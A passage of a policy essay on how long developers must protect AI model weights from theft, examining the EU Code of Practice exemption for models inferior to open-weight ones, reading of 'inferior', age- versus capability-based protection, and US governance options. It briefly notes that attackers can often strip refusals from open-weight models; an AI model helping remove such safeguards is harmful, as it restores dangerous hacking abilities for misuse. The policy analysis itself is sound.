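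Buyers' ignorance could also keep security spending low for models of every age. Customers can compare two models' prices and test their answers, but they cannot inspect the developers' defences. A company that pays for better security therefore has trouble charging more for it. Mitch and colleagues say competitive pressure and inconsistent practices raise doubts about whether voluntary commitments are adequate. Those doubts apply however long a model stays valuable.

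Low spending is therefore consistent with the depreciation argument but not good evidence for it. The Grok releases are better evidence, because the model's age seems to have mattered, but they come from one company that later missed its own schedule.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced abilities. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Zacherl (2025) reproduces the full text on *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting. AI for Less Suffering records that xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced that it would not sign.

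Commitment 6 of that chapter requires signatories to protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. A signatory that keeps a retired model on its servers must therefore go on guarding it. A company in xAI's position would end the duty for Grok 2.5 by publishing that model's weights.

The commitment also contains an exemption that resembles the depreciation argument. A company need not protect a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A falling price or a better closed rival does not trigger the exemption, so it is much narrower than a rule based on commercial value.

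The protection the Code requires may also fall short of stopping a state. Each company must choose which attackers to defend against, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. That is about a tenth of the staff and budget in RAND's definition of a standard state operation. Companies must also consider "other expected threat actors" in view of what their models can do. These could include states, but the Code does not say when they would.

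### A closed model that is behind in general but ahead in hacking

Suppose an open-weight model beats a five-month-old closed model on a general index but is worse at hacking. Whether the exemption applies depends on the meaning of "inferior", which can be read in at least four ways.

| Meaning of "inferior" | Does the developer have to protect the model? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on a general index | No | Attackers cannot download an equally good hacking model |
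| Worse at one thing or more | No | Almost every closed model would be exempt |
| Worse at everything | Yes | A small advantage in something harmless, such as writing poetry, would keep the duty alive |
| Worse at everything dangerous | Yes, until an open-weight model matches its hacking ability | Somebody has to test the dangerous abilities of both models |

Comparing models' dangerous abilities makes the most sense. The Code's introduction states that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. An appendix lists 14 capabilities that could create such risk, starting with offensive hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exemption that ignored the difference in hacking ability would remove protection while theft of the model could still add considerable harm.

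The wording does not settle the matter, though. Another part of the Code gives companies lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no more than negligibly higher on tests of general or dangerous capabilities, and the company must allow a margin for error. The drafters did not put this standard into Commitment 6, so a company could argue that they meant its exemption to be easier to get. A regulator could instead use the stricter standard as a guide to what "inferior" should mean.

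Something close to the hard case arose on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then nearly five months old, must have scored lower than Kimi on Raschka's index, because the first closed model to match Kimi came out months after Fable 5. But if Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi's training worked, Fable 5 was probably still better at hacking.

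Using a general index could exempt many models at once. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 1 September, and open-weight models held the next four. If the weights of those four open models were already downloadable, every closed model outside the top four would be exempt.

Whether a model still leads also depends on the statistical test. By Epoch AI's estimates for early 2026, a typical five-month-old model would have lost its lead if a statistical tie counts as catching up, but not under the stricter test. It would probably still be ahead on private benchmarks.

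Even within hacking, how two models compare can depend on which skill is tested. GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos 5 at making programs crash but not at building working attacks. A regulator should give more weight to the second skill.

The Code also requires developers to compare their model with a single open-weight model. Suppose one open-weight model is better than the closed model at hacking and another is better at biology, but neither is better at both. An attacker could download both and would gain little from stealing the closed model, but the developer would still have to protect its weights. This rule is cautious, but it places some burden on the developer.

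### Who decides when protection can end

In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether the exemption applies, because Commitment 6 does not require it to ask permission. A company that claims a model is "similarly safe or safer" must justify the claim in its report to the AI Office, but the Code has no equivalent requirement for the exemption. A developer that wants to save money can therefore choose a favourable benchmark.

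The AI Office can challenge that choice. It has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models with fines since 2 August 2026. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, so relying on the exemption carries some legal risk.

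The guidance issued in 2026 does not resolve the hard case. The Commission's questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July, do not explain the exemption. On 17 July, companies and officials discussed a related problem: whether a company may go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that companies should use clauses that allow this only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This suggests the office might be wary of letting one company's conduct lower the standard for others, but its statement was not a ruling on weight security.

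The EU AI Act also favours older models by giving companies until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If a model launched just before the 2025 cutoff lost half its profit every four months, less than 2% of its original profit would remain by the 2027 deadline, although its dangerous abilities might still be unmatched.

The Act also defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. For now, it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk, which keeps many older models covered. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expect hundreds of models to pass that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise it or otherwise limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier. That would spare smaller companies duties meant for the leading developers.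 But a closed model could then lose its protection when newer closed models overtook it, even if attackers could not download anything as dangerous.

### When the open model avoids dangerous tasks

An open-weight model may do badly on hacking tests because its developer trained it to refuse, or because it never learned the skill. The difference matters for the exemption because attackers can often remove refusals. Unlike a model that lacks the skill, one that merely refuses may still be a good substitute for a stolen model.

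The Code's testing rules require companies to bring out a model's full abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and they mention further training as one way to do this. The AI Office would get the right comparison if it applied the same standard to the exemption, because testers would then try to remove the refusals from both models before comparing them. An open-weight model that then hacked as well as the closed one would count as a substitute.

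Under the Code, such comparisons also concern a single version of each model. A developer may have an internal version with fewer safeguards than the one it sells, and the public version might look inferior to an open-weight model when the internal version does not. If the developer relaxed protection because of how the public version compared, it could leave the more dangerous internal weights exposed.

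With a general index, Moonshot's effort to make its model worse at hacking would perversely free its competitors from having to guard models that are better at hacking.

### Protection that changes with a model's age

One way to correct the incentive is to protect weights most strongly before release and for the first few months afterwards, when a theft would do the developer the most harm and be most useful to a state's research. This would also avoid spending the same amount on every old model indefinitely.

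Relaxing controls on older models would save less than it seems. Suppose a developer applies its strictest controls to each model for three months of testing and four months after release, and launches a new model every three months. It would have two or three models under those controls at any time. It could use a smaller secure facility than if it kept every old model there, but it would always need one.

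An age limit accounts for a model's loss of commercial value but not for the harm it could do to others. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safe after four months. A better rule would set a minimum period of strict protection and extend it until attackers could get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. Once a developer no longer needs to run a model, it can protect the weights cheaply by storing them offline or deleting them. Deletion ends the developer's duty under the Code, but the developer can then no longer study the model or sell it again.

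### Duties based on capability

Rules based on dangerous capabilities address harm to others more directly. If two closed models can each help with the same serious attack, both need protection, even if one leads the market and the other has hardly any customers. The duty to protect them would last until an equally dangerous open-weight model appeared or better defences made the ability much less harmful.

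The Code goes part of the way towards this. It asks companies to define risk levels by what models can do, and lets them strengthen security in stages as capabilities grow. But the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET considers it important that they must set these limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them when a profitable release is near. A company could still set a generous limit from the start.

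Capability rules would cost more over time because, as training gets cheaper, more companies would reach a given threshold, including small ones that could not afford a highly secure data centre. Mitch and his co-authors recommend adjusting requirements to a company's risk and resources. However, if small companies had looser requirements for weight security, thieves could target whichever company had the weakest defences.

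### Four ways to make companies comply

Developers also need a reason to follow such rules. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches to governance for the United States and rate the security each would probably achieve. The last column of the table applies these approaches to the problem of ageing AI models.

| Model | What a developer risks by not taking part or complying | Security rating | Does the pressure weaken as a model ages? |
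|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Penalties, public exposure or suspension of its operations | High | Not if the duty depends on capability |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Loss of federal business | Medium | Only slightly, if the developer still wants to sell newer models |
| Certification by an industry body | Damage to its reputation | Medium to low | Yes, if customers care only about the models they use |
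| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing | Low | Yes, because the developer's own losses still set its budget |

Government standards would deal best with harm to others. Congress would pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers and test their defences by trying to break in. Mitch and colleagues consider this the option with the greatest potential to stop attacks by states. It would also be the most expensive for companies and could slow innovation.

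A threat to suspend a model would deter its developer less as the model aged, when the developer would also have less interest in protecting it. In the worked example, suspending a new model for its first month would cost the developer about $460 million in gross profit, more than the $190 million that a $10 billion social loss would justify spending on security. Eight months after launch, a month's suspension would cost only about $115 million. Suspending the developer's other models too, or fining it an amount unrelated to the old model's sales, would avoid this problem.

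Federal authorisation would partly solve the depreciation problem because it would apply to the developer rather than to a single model. A company that wanted government contracts for its next model would have to maintain its security even as its current model lost value. But a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up federal customers, so the government could not make them too strict.

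Industry certification would mainly help buyers who cannot judge security for themselves. Independent auditors would check each company, and a public register would list those that passed. A secure company could then attract customers who value protection. But those customers would have little reason to pay to prevent an attack on strangers. Mitch and colleagues also expect the industry to set weaker standards to encourage companies to join.

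Self-regulation would not change the incentive, but government help could make security cheaper. Agencies could share intelligence about attackers, test companies' defences and help vet their staff. Much of this help would protect successive models, so it would remain useful after any one of them stopped selling.

Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous officials think AI systems are and on whether market incentives are enough to control the risk. If a model is still dangerous after it stops selling, its short commercial life is a reason for binding rules.
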